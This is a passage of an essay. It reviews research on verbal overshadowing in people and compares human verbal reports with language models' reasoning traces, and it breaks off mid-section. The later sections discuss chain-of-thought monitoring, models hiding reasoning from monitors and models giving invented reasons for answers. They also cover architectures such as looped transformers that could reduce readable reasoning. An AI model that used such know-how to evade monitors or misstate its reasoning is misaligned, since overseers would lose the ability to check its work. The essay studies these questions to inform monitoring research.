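The difference matters to the police. Few real witnesses are at risk if describing a face does harm only when the line-up follows within minutes, because police rarely hold one that soon. But most are at risk if the harm comes from describing a face after the memory of it has begun to fade, because few witnesses give a description right after the crime.

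There is some evidence for both. Kimberly Finger and Kathy Pezdek found that the harm shrank when people waited between describing a face and trying to recognise it. Finger later found that it also shrank when people listened to music or worked on a maze in between. But Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, compared descriptions that people wrote immediately with descriptions they wrote 20 minutes later. The later ones had a lower ratio of details that set the robber apart to details that would fit almost anyone. A detail like "short brown hair" helps little when all the men in the line-up have it.

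Timing doesn't always make a difference, though. Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, tested 509 people, from seven-year-olds to adults, with a two-minute close-up video of a man's face. Some people described him and saw the photographs immediately, some waited a day before describing him, and some waited a day between describing him and seeing the photographs. Overall, 39% of the describers identified him, compared with 64% of people who had named four-legged animals instead. The delays had no detectable effect on how well people did, but with the participants spread over four age groups and three schedules, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

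### Three explanations

*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews three explanations. The first is that the words interfere with the memory. A witness who writes "thin nose" may later look for a thin nose, even if the robber's nose was average. The second is that describing a face shifts people to a different way of looking. People normally recognise a face by its overall appearance, but they have to describe it feature by feature, and they may still be looking at features when they see the photographs. The third is that describing makes people more cautious. After struggling for five minutes to describe a man, a witness may doubt that she remembers him well enough to accuse anyone.

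| Explanation | When describing should do most harm | Effect on line-ups without the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Words interfere | When the description is wrong or also fits other people | More false picks |
| Looking at features | When people have just been describing something | More false picks |
| Caution | When people are allowed to pick nobody | Fewer false picks |

Meissner, Brigham and Kelley found good evidence for interference. They made some participants fill 25 lines with details about a face, even if they had to guess, and these participants were the most likely to have trouble recognising it. The participants presumably invented details and later relied on them. But the requirement could also have shaken their confidence, which would fit the caution explanation.

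Several experiments, including Dehon and colleagues', have found no relationship between how well people describe a face and how well they recognise it. If interference were the whole explanation, people who write better descriptions should be better at recognising the face. Describing one thing can also harm memory for another. When Brown and Lloyd-Jones showed people 13 faces and had them describe only the last, those people became worse at recognising the other 12. In an experiment by Westerman and Larsen, describing a car made people worse at recognising a face, which is hard to explain by false details from the description getting into their memory of the face.

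These results make more sense if describing something changes how people look at things. Macrae and Lewis tested this idea without having anyone describe anything. After the robbery video, they showed people large letters made of small ones, such as a big S made of little Js. People who named the small letters were worse at identifying the robber than people who had read an unrelated text, and people who named the large letters were better. This idea can also explain Finger's results, since music or a maze might help people return to their usual way of looking. But Chin and Schooler admit that hardly anyone had directly measured whether describing a face makes people attend more to details.

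The evidence that describing a face makes people more cautious comes mainly from Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky. In their experiments, people who had described the culprit did worse when he was in the line-up but better when he wasn't, because they were less willing to pick anyone. When everyone had to choose a face, describing him did not make them less accurate. Other researchers have found harm even when people had to choose, so caution can't explain every case.

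None of the three explanations requires the original memory to disappear. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino cite another of the 1990 experiments, in which giving people less time to choose a face reduced the harm. They take this to mean that people still have the visual memory and consult it before the verbal one interferes.

### Telling worse memory from more caution

The robber was in every line-up in 1990 and 2014, so these experiments could show that describers picked him less often, but not whether describers would also have accused fewer innocent people. They might have, because among the people who failed to pick the robber in 2014, describers were more likely to say he wasn't there and less likely to pick someone else.

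To test whether describing a culprit makes people more cautious or makes their memory worse, experimenters show some people a line-up in which an innocent man replaces the culprit. They can then compare correct identifications with false ones. More caution should reduce both. Worse memory should make people less able to tell the culprit from an innocent man, however willing they are to choose.

The two are hard to separate with a single pair of figures, so researchers use receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. Suppose that 100 witnesses see a line-up with the culprit and another 100 see one with an innocent suspect. Among the witnesses who say they are certain, 20 pick the culprit and 1 picks the innocent suspect. Adding those who are fairly sure raises the figures to 40 and 4, and including everyone who made a choice raises them to 55 and 10. Researchers then plot correct picks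 against false picks, and the three points form a curve.

Now suppose another group of witnesses describe the culprit first, and only 40 of them pick him. If 4 of their counterparts pick the innocent man, the group is on the same curve as before and has only become more cautious. If 8 do, the group is on a lower curve, and its memory is worse. Researchers compare the curves by the area under each, and a larger area means people are better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

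Wilson and colleagues repeated the robbery experiments with this method. When people described the robber straight after the video, 52% picked him, compared with 49% of those who hadn't described him, and the areas under the curves didn't differ significantly. When people described him 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, the area under the curve was smaller for describers. They also picked fewer innocent men, but the drop was too small for caution to explain the whole difference. The same pattern appeared when people saw a single photograph and had to say whether it was the robber.

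Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, used the more harmful order with a new video of a middle-aged man stealing a handbag from a parked car. They tested 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 aged 60 or over. Among the younger people, describing the thief reduced correct identifications from 60% to 44%, but it also reduced the share who wrongly picked someone when he wasn't in the line-up, from about a third to under a fifth. Older people did worse overall, and describing affected them in much the same way, with correct identifications falling from 37% to 20%. The areas under the curves were slightly smaller for describers in both age groups, but neither difference was statistically significant.

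A detective or juror wants to know how far to trust a witness who picks the suspect. Suppose the police have the right man half the time, and an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than anyone else in the line-up. An identification would then be correct about 92% of the time without a description and 93% with one, based on Holdstock and colleagues' figures for younger people. Describing the thief lost the police a good many identifications, but it didn't make the remaining ones less trustworthy.

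So describing seems to have harmed memory in one set of experiments and mainly increased caution in another, even though the schedule was the same. Holdstock and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is the choice of faces. Everyone in an experiment sees the same video, so the thousands of participants had only two criminals to remember between them, and one man's face may be harder to describe than the other's.

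### A neural network that describes faces

Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, tried to show that interference could explain more than its critics thought. They built a small neural network and trained it both to recognise simple drawings of faces and to label their features. There were 64 faces, made from four kinds of eyes, four noses and four mouths. The network had only two words for each feature, so "drooping eyes" covered both large and small drooping eyes, and any full description fitted eight different faces. (Researchers have since given face-matching tasks to language models as well.)

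The network learned 32 of the faces and then had to tell them from the other 32. Hatano and colleagues set its threshold for calling a face familiar so that it was right 65% of the time, about as often as the people in the 1990 experiment. They then switched on some of its words before showing it a face, to imitate someone who has just described one:

- When the words fitted both the old faces and the new ones, accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing.
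- When the words fitted only the old faces, accuracy was 66%, so describing did no harm.
- When the words described some unrelated face, accuracy again fell to 50%.

The last result answers the objection about the car and the 12 undescribed faces. The network's words and pictures pass through the same 20 internal units, so any description leaves those units in a state that affects how the network processes the next picture. Describing can therefore do harm even without a separate way of looking.

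The network's results also suggest why good descriptions don't reliably help people. A correct description can still do harm if it fits the other men in the line-up equally well. In one comparison, the network did better with a description that matched only a third of the culprit's face but fitted no one else than with one that matched the culprit perfectly but also fitted everyone else. Experimenters had usually checked descriptions only against the culprit.

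This shows that interference could produce these effects, but not that it does so in people. The network is much simpler than a witness, with only six words and 64 cartoon faces, and Hatano and colleagues had to decide how long the words stayed active in each case. The network's mistakes also seem to differ from people's. In the example they examine most closely, the words made the network classify a new face as familiar, which in a line-up would be a false identification. But in the 2014 and 2022 experiments, giving a description made people less likely to pick the wrong man.

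### When describing a face helps

Describing faces can also improve people's memory for them. In *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from 2012 and 2013 in which 209 students looked at two sets of 14 young men's faces. After each face disappeared, the students spent 30 seconds on a task. Some described each face in one set, either by its features or by what the man seemed to be like, and counted backwards after each face in the other set. The rest counted backwards for one set and did addition for the other. All of them then spent five minutes on a sudoku before the memory test.

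The students who had described faces were better at telling faces they had seen from new ones. They averaged about 0.74 on a standard measure where zero means guessing, compared with 0.41 for those who had described none. Whether they had described features or personality made little difference. Students described each face immediately and saw many others before the test, the opposite of the harmful schedule in the robbery experiments. However, counting and adding may have harmed memory, which could explain part of the advantage.

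Students who listed more features of a face were slightly more confident about it later, but no better at remembering which set it had come from. Writing more about a man's character went with better memory for the set, but not with greater confidence. A police officer might therefore put too much trust in a witness who lists many features. These are only correlations, since nobody told the students how many words to write.

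*When do words hurt?*, by Brown, Brandimonte and Wickham (2014), similarly reports that the demands of the final memory test can weaken or even reverse the harm from describing. If so, how much describing a face helps or hurts memory for it depends on whether the words are useful for the test that follows.

### People who notice more than they can say

How much describing something impairs recognition may also depend on who describes it. In 1996, Joseph Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, either describe it or do something else, and then try to pick it out from several others. Some of the tasters didn't drink wine, some drank it but had no training, and some were professionals or had taken wine seminars.

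Describing the wine made only the untrained drinkers worse. Chin and Schooler explain that the trained tasters had words for what they noticed, and that people who never drank wine didn't notice much. The untrained drinkers could taste differences they couldn't name, so they may have written "fruity" about a wine they could have told apart from five other fruity ones.

People choose whether to drink wine and whether to take classes, so the three groups could have differed in other ways. In 2004, Melcher and Schooler addressed this by training people themselves, using mushrooms instead of wine. After the training, describing a mushroom harmed recognition in people who had learned to tell mushrooms apart by eye, but tended to help those who had learned facts and terms. Ryan and Schooler had also found that describing faces did the most harm in people who were good at recognising them but had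 low school or college grades, which the study used as a rough measure of verbal ability.

These findings suggest that asking people for a description is risky when they can perceive more than they have words for, and that supplying better words first can reduce the risk. The novices who learned to sex chicks from a single sheet improved a great deal because someone had already worked out which words to give them.

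The same problem may affect people's preferences. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them agreed less with a consumer magazine's experts than those who didn't. Asking for reasons is a Level 3 request in Ericsson and Simon's terms, and it may have led the students to judge the jams by whatever was easiest to mention, such as how lumpy they were. But the students may have had good reasons to disagree with the experts.

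Sieck, Quinn and Schooler found a similar effect when they asked people how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs had the same underlying plot, while others shared only surface details such as names and places. People who had to list their reasons were worse at telling the two kinds apart, perhaps because shared names are easier to point to than a shared plot.

### Insight puzzles

In most of these experiments, people put something into words and then did the task. Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks (1993) reported that talking during the task can also hurt performance, at least on insight puzzles, which people tend to solve suddenly after giving up a mistaken assumption. In a well-known example, someone offers an antique coin dealer a bronze coin with an emperor's head on one side and the date 544 BC on the other. The dealer calls the police instead of buying it, and the puzzle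 is to explain why. Nobody in 544 BC could have known when Christ would be born, so the coin must be a fake.

People who had to think aloud solved fewer insight puzzles than people who worked silently, but did just as well on step-by-step problems. Schooler and his colleagues concluded that insight depends partly on processes that people can't put into words, and that talking interferes with them. Chin and Schooler connect this with the idea that words shift attention to details. They cite an experiment by Förster, Friedman and Liberman in which people who imagined their lives a year ahead solved more insight puzzles, but did worse on logic puzzles, than people who imagined the next day. This result makes the idea more plausible, although nobody in that experiment had to describe their thinking.

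The result is hard to reconcile with Ericsson and Simon's theory that merely voicing one's thoughts shouldn't change them. It also doesn't fit the average of no effect across 94 think-aloud studies, though some studies can show an effect even when the average is zero. But later researchers have had trouble replicating the result.

In 2004, Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg had people think aloud during the candle problem, which asks them to fix a candle to a wall using only a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Thinking aloud didn't make people less likely to solve it. Ken Gilhooly, Evridiki Fioratou and Nicola Henretty (2010) tested 80 people on several kinds of problem. Thinking aloud did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, whether or not they required insight. It did no more harm on insight problems than on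 others.

Ericsson and Simon would class talking about spatial thoughts as Level 2 verbalization, which slows people down, so they might solve fewer problems when time is limited. Some insight puzzles involve rearranging shapes, so the 1993 result may have had more to do with spatial thinking than with insight. Researchers also disagree about which puzzles count as insight puzzles, and thinking aloud may disrupt some kinds of insight but not others.

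The effect of talking may also vary between people. Heejung Kim (2002) had East Asian American and European American students solve reasoning problems, some of them while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud made the East Asian American students perform worse but not the others, even though all of them were native English speakers. Chin and Schooler suggest that the East Asian American students were less used to the piecemeal thinking that talking encourages. An experiment with only one of these groups would have given a misleading answer about the other.

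### Golfers

If describing a skill does the most harm when people can do more than they can put into words, sport should be a good place to look for the effect. In *Overthinking Skilled Motor Performance* (2008), Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson had golfers practise an unfamiliar putt until they could sink it three times in a row. The golfers then spent five minutes either describing how they had putted, in as much detail as possible, or doing an unrelated verbal task. Afterwards, they putted until they had again sunk three in a row.

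The better golfers needed about twice as many putts after describing what they were doing, while the weaker golfers did no worse. This resembles the wine result, since a beginner has less skill for words to interfere with. But the better golfers were only of intermediate standard. They might correspond to the untrained wine drinkers, in which case a professional with a coach's vocabulary could describe a putt without putting worse afterward.

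Psychologists who study skilled movement have usually blamed poor performance on attention rather than words. In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr found that experienced golfers wrote longer descriptions of how to putt in general than novices did, but remembered less about the putt they had just made. When they used an odd, S-shaped putter, they remembered much more. Beilock and Carr concluded that normal putting had become automatic and left little in memory, whereas the strange putter forced the golfers to attend to their movements again. They argued that pressure can also make players monitor each part of the swing, which breaks a smooth movement into the separate steps of a beginner.

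The following year, with Clare MacMahon and Janet Starkes, they tested what happens when skilled people attend to their own movements. Experienced golfers putted less accurately when they had to say "stop" exactly when they finished their swing than when they listened for a particular sound. Experienced footballers dribbled more slowly when they had to track which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Novices did better when they attended to their feet, and so did the experienced players when they used their weaker foot. The effect therefore depended on how practised the movement was, even within the same person.

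Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, thinks people have drawn too broad a conclusion from such experiments. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she argues that experts often think about what they are doing while they do it well, and that this can help them. A golfer who has to say "stop" at the end of a swing is attending to something she would normally have no reason to notice. That may itself be distracting, so the experiment doesn't show that her usual thoughts about her swing do any harm. Laboratory tasks also give people little reason to try their hardest, and many of the "experts" are good amateurs.

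Montero relies partly on what dancers and athletes say about their own experience, and the evidence about confabulation gives some reason to be cautious about these reports. A dancer can probably report that she was thinking about her arms during a leap, because she was attending to them, but she is less able to tell whether this improved the leap.

Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016). They suggest that experts leave the details of a movement to automatic processes and use their attention for strategy, and that they need more attention as the task gets harder. A golfer facing a long putt on a slope may think hard about the ball's curve and speed without thinking about her wrists. This would explain why Beilock and Carr's golfers remembered so little about an ordinary putt. They had little to decide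 on a flat, easy surface, and the questions mostly concerned movements they didn't need to think about.

On this view, asking a golfer to describe the slope before she putts should be fairly safe, and asking about her grip should be riskier. Flegal and Anderson asked golfers to describe everything at once, so their experiment can't show which part of the description hurt their putting.

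## How far a reasoning trace resembles a human verbal report

A golfer's wrists do their work without words, and so does a single forward pass of a language model. This likeness suggests an argument for expecting reasoning traces to have the same faults as people's reports:

1. Skilled people do part of their work through processes that leave them nothing to report.
2. If someone asks them to describe those processes anyway, they guess, or the attempt disturbs what they are doing.
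3. A model's forward pass is related to its trace as a person's automatic processing is related to speech.
4. So traces will leave out much of what drives a model's behaviour, will sometimes contain invented reasons, and will sometimes make the model worse at its task.

The studies of typists and ball catchers support premise 1, but "nothing to report" is too strong for some experts, because the surgeons supplied many of their missing steps once an interviewer asked. Premise 2 holds better for explaining than for thinking aloud, which made no difference on average across 94 studies. But having to explain helped people on average, and the harm from describing the bank robber depended heavily on timing. So even if models were exactly like people, we could conclude only that putting something into words sometimes does harm, and we would still need to know when.

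Premise 3 is the most doubtful, though one result fits it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside other parts that calculate. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying.

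The model's explanation closely resembles that of the ball catchers who said they watched for the top of the ball's flight. The model described the method schools teach, which is also what anyone who had never looked inside the network would guess. But it had no reasoning trace to draw on when it explained its answer. Premise 3 is much less convincing when a model reasons in writing before it answers.

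### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The main objection to premise 3 is that a trace is working memory as well as a report. A person who thinks aloud would usually have had the same thoughts in silence. The woman multiplying 36 by 24, for example, has 144 in mind whether or not she says it. A model, however, can't carry on working without some of the words it has written.

Korbak and colleagues base this objection on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and results move only upwards through them. To see why this matters, suppose that ten boxes each contain the number of another box:

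| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number inside | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

In a toy task, a network must open box 3, go to the box whose number is inside, and continue until it has opened eight boxes. The numbers inside are 7, 1, 9, 6, 10, 2, 8 and 5, in that order, so the answer is 5. The network has four layers, each of which can open one box, so if it has to answer immediately, it gets only as far as 6. If it can write down the 6, that number becomes part of the input, and the next forward pass can start from it at the bottom layer and reach 5.

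The number of layers a computation needs depends on how many steps must happen one after another, not on the total amount of work. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, so it needs only three layers.

The boxes have a shortcut too. A network's first layer could work out where two openings lead from every box, the second could combine these results to get four openings, and the third could get eight. A network that had learned to do this would reach 5 in three layers without writing anything. So it is hard to be sure that a task requires a trace. Computer scientists think some problems, including certain planning problems, have no such shortcut, but this depends on unproven conjectures.

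In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest unreadable path through a network by counting simple operations, each on at most two numbers. They calculate upper limits because nobody can generally find the shortest way to do a computation. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

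Redwood Research uses a similar measure and gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens of text, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 operations, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. If this model writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, the chain can be up to about a thousand times as long, but it has to pass through a readable token about every 4,920 operations.

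Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this trace by default. They base the second claim on models having learned to write from human text. The argument from the number of layers shows only that the information is somewhere in the text, and a network could in principle use ordinary words to mean something else.

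They also distinguish tasks that require a model to write out its reasoning from those where it merely tends to. A monitor can learn something in both cases, but a change in training could remove the tendency, while the need would remain until the model became more capable. It is unclear how many dangerous actions require long reasoning.

### Text that does the work and text that explains it

When the toy network writes "6" and continues from there, the text is part of the computation. If someone then asks how it got 5 and it lists the boxes, it is explaining an answer it has already reached. A reader can't always tell these apart by whether the text comes before or after the stated answer, since a trace can also be a justification for an answer the model settled on before stating it.

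An experimenter can test whether a network relies on its note by changing the text. Suppose the experimenter replaces the 6 with a 4 before the second forward pass. A network that relies on the note will open boxes 4, 3, 7 and 1 and answer 9. If the network still answers 5, it reached that answer without relying on the note.

Barez and colleagues describe a trace as causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer. In their example, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12, and it still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may still have used the step originally, because networks often have several routes to the same result, and one can take over when researchers block another. Editing a trace can also produce text unlike what the model normally writes, and the model may behave oddly for that reason alone.

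A causal trace can still be incomplete. The 6 is essential to the toy network's answer, but it doesn't show how the network got there from box 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly compare a token to a snapshot of part of a computation. Models often write out their reasoning as well, because they learned from people who did, but the need for working memory doesn't guarantee that they will.

In Ericsson and Simon's terms, the 6 is most like a Level 1 remark such as "one forty four". Both are intermediate results that make little sense to anyone who isn't following the task. But the woman says "one forty four" because she already has the number in mind, while the network can start its next pass from 6 only because it wrote the 6 down. Someone doing the sum on paper is a closer match, because she might not be able to finish without it.

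Level 2 might correspond to a model describing a photograph or a maze before answering a question about it. Ericsson and Simon expected people to go through the same steps at this level, only more slowly. There is less reason to expect this of a model, because each word of the description becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

Explaining an answer and following a rule about what the trace may contain are both Level 3 verbalization. Asking a model for reasons before it answers can change the answer, as it can in people. An explanation given after the answer can affect only what the model does next.

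The levels also depend on the idea of heeded information, and it isn't clear what this would be in a model. The obvious candidate is the text so far, but it doesn't fade after a few seconds as heeded information does in a person, and a model can go back to a sentence it wrote thousands of tokens earlier. A sentence such as "17 × 20 is 340" can also belong to more than one level, since it supplies a number for later use and tells the reader where the number came from.

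### What sceptics and defenders of traces disagree about

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model works. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Their evidence includes experiments in which reordering multiple-choice options reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, while the models' explanations never mentioned the order. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4, and the model invented arithmetic that led to 4.

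Models also make mistakes in their traces that don't affect the answer. A model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, when adding up the sides, without noting the correction. A person who misspoke might do the same, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer than the model did.

Barez and colleagues trace the problem to the way networks compute in parallel. To divide 24 by 3, a network may recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and carry out the division, all at the same time. A sequence of sentences is likely to describe only one of these routes.

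Subbarao Kambhampati's research group goes further and questions whether the meaning of the text matters at all. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues report that models trained on random or corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that when models could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, they solved problems they had previously failed. If extra tokens help regardless of their meaning, improved performance is poor evidence that a model is using the reasoning in its trace.

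The serial-depth argument partly accounts for the dots. They give the network more places to work in parallel, but a dot is the same whatever the network has just worked out, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Dots might therefore help a network add many numbers at once, but they wouldn't help the toy network get past box 6 unless it knew the shortcut.

The corrupted traces are harder to dismiss because they suggest that a model can learn to benefit from text without using its ordinary meaning. Defenders can reply that these researchers deliberately trained models on misleading text, while most models learn ordinary language first and have little reason to abandon it. That is a good reason not to assume the result applies to every reasoning model, but it doesn't rule out the same thing happening by accident. Korbak and colleagues themselves cite earlier research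 in which models drifted from readable English when training rewarded only the outcome.

Defenders have a stronger reply to examples such as the square root of 144. A model that can answer without a trace has no need to put its real method there, so these cases show little about tasks that are too long to do in activations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to experiments in which models could do well only by reasoning in writing, and then struggled to hide that reasoning from a monitor. But some of the sceptics' examples come from harder problems. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made leaps a careful mathematician would not accept on university-level competition problems and still got the right answer, perhaps because they had memorised it.

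Barez and colleagues want a trace to disclose all the relevant causes of an answer, while a monitor may need only one incriminating sentence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading traces as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, which could be true even if most traces were poor explanations. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace may be part of the model's actual computation on complex tasks, and suggest judging its faithfulness task by task.

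### Differences that have no human equivalent

People choose their words partly to suit a listener, but no one adjusts their brains in response to what they say, in the way developers adjust a model during training. Training that rewards only correct answers should make the trace more useful to the model, but not necessarily to a reader. Grading only the final answer for style can also change the trace, because the same network writes both.

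This influence can be helpful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable for different reasons, such as training to shorten the traces or to get past a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. However, a trace can be informative about an output without accurately describing the process that produced it, just as a person who always announces her decision before giving false reasons for it is still predictable.

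What a model writes also becomes part of its input, which could make a bad description more harmful than it is for a witness. Finger's witnesses partly recovered after listening to music or working on a maze, but a misleading phrase stays in a model's input. The original question or picture usually stays there too, however. A model that has written "thin nose" can still use the photograph, whereas the witnesses could not watch the robbery video again. Verbal overshadowing could therefore be weaker in models when the original material is still available.

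Researchers can also investigate a model in ways that would be impossible or unethical with a person. They can rerun it from the same sentence in its trace, change a word, or replace the activations from one run with those from another and see whether the answer changes. Psychologists had to infer from eye movements that chess players were still thinking about the smothered mate. With a model, researchers can look for an idea directly in the activations, although they often can't tell what those activations mean.

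### Networks that need fewer words

The serial-depth argument applies to a particular model design, which developers can change. Looped transformers, for example, reuse layers, which makes depth easier to add, and Redwood Research estimates that just doubling depth would equal years of growth in ordinary models. Reusing layers doesn't necessarily make a model deeper, though, since 60 layers used twice are about as deep as 120 layers used once.

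Other designs could do far more of their reasoning without writing it down. In continuous latent reasoning, the network feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If the 60-layer model above did this a thousand times, it could complete a chain of nearly five million operations without writing any text. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a network that still writes tokens but also passes activations from each token to the next. Its trace might look normal, but the network would no longer depend on the text to continue a long chain of reasoning.

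Whether a step counts as hidden can also be a matter of judgement. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces many tokens together and revises them over repeated passes. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't read the intermediate states, and only 1.1 times if they can. Redwood Research's own measure counts ordinary tokens as readable even when training has made the trace hard to follow, so a low score doesn't guarantee a readable trace. Redwood counts them this way because it wants developers to be able to calculate the depth before they train a model.

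This became a public argument in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra used looping. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes, thought this could prove the biggest setback so far for AI safety and security if the report was right. Several experts were less worried about Astra's own traces than about other companies copying and extending the technique, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

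Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company's current models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Redwood says greater depth could plausibly explain why Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, but that the cause is unclear.

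Raschka doubts that looping is responsible. In an essay that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 published as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he argues that better models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to do about as well, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. He is right that a short trace can be complete. But a better model may also do more steps without writing them, and Pachocki and colleagues found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text and with some design changes.

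### Six predictions

The analogy with people is good enough to suggest where traces might fail, and the differences suggest where they should do better than human reports. Together they lead to predictions that experiments could contradict:

1. Traces will be most complete when a model can't do the task without them. If researchers make a task longer until the model fails without writing, more of the necessary steps should appear in its trace. Finding that a model had regularly hidden long reasoning inside unrelated text would count against this. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that it has seen no evidence of this, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.
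2. Explanations that a model gives after answering will be less accurate than the trace it wrote on the way to the answer. The gap should be largest when the model needed the trace. It may disappear on easy questions, where both could be justifications.
3. Writing will hurt performance mainly when language fits the material badly, as with faces, shapes or patterns that are easier to learn from examples than from rules. It should do less harm when the model can still consult the original material. Widespread harm on arithmetic or logic would suggest that something other than verbal overshadowing was responsible.
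4. As models get better at working without words, their traces will cover less of what they do. Routine steps should disappear first, as they do when people practise a skill. To test this, researchers would have to show that a model still performs the missing steps, since it might have found a shorter method.
5. Demands about what a trace may contain will distort it more than leaving the model free to write what it likes. This is the counterpart of Ericsson and Simon's warning about Level 3 requests. Rewarding a model for having an inoffensive trace should be riskier than rewarding only its answers, though Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that some demands can make traces more informative.
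6. Models will give false reasons most often when the real cause is one that people wouldn't think of, such as the order of the options. Their explanations should then resemble the guesses of someone who has seen only the question, as with Nisbett and Wilson's observers. If a model explained its unusual influences much more accurately than such an outsider could, this would be good evidence that it has some access to its own processing.

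## When written reasoning lowers a model's performance

Psychologists have found several tasks on which people do worse when they put things into words, so one way to test the comparison is to give models the same tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of them. Models answered each question once directly and once after reasoning in writing. A lower score with a trace is good evidence of reactivity, because the only thing added was the chance to write.

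### Letter strings and faces

One of the tasks was Reber's artificial grammar task. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars, showed the model 15 valid strings from one of them, and asked it whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the rest had one wrong letter. In 1993, Fallshore and Schooler found that people did worse on a task like this if they had to verbalise.

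Another task followed the bank robber experiment. The model saw a computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five more pictures. All the faces fitted the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair. Four models did both tasks:

| Model | Strings, direct | Strings, with reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
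| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |

Guessing would give 50% on the strings and 20% on the faces. Four Llama models also did the string task, and all scored 2 to 9 points lower with reasoning. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with reasoning, and only slightly. All six models tested on the faces did worse with reasoning, although one model's drop could easily be chance. That model and another scored below 20% with or without reasoning, often because they answered that every picture showed the same person.

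In one reasoning trace, GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings were seven letters long, and it rejected the valid string DGBDQC for having only six. In fact, nine of the 15 examples had five or six letters.

The face results are more surprising, because the models had access to all six pictures throughout. Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 problems in which the candidates had different descriptions, so a phrase like "long red hair" could identify the right one. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 61% to 32% when it wrote out its reasoning. Writing should have done little harm on these problems if words do harm because they fit too many faces, as in Hatano and colleagues' network.

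GPT-4o might have described the faces well enough but lost track of which picture was which. To check this, Liu and colleagues showed it two pictures at a time and asked whether they were of the same person. Written reasoning still lowered accuracy, from 72% to 62%, but this smaller drop is less certain because the test had only 100 problems.

### A rule with exceptions

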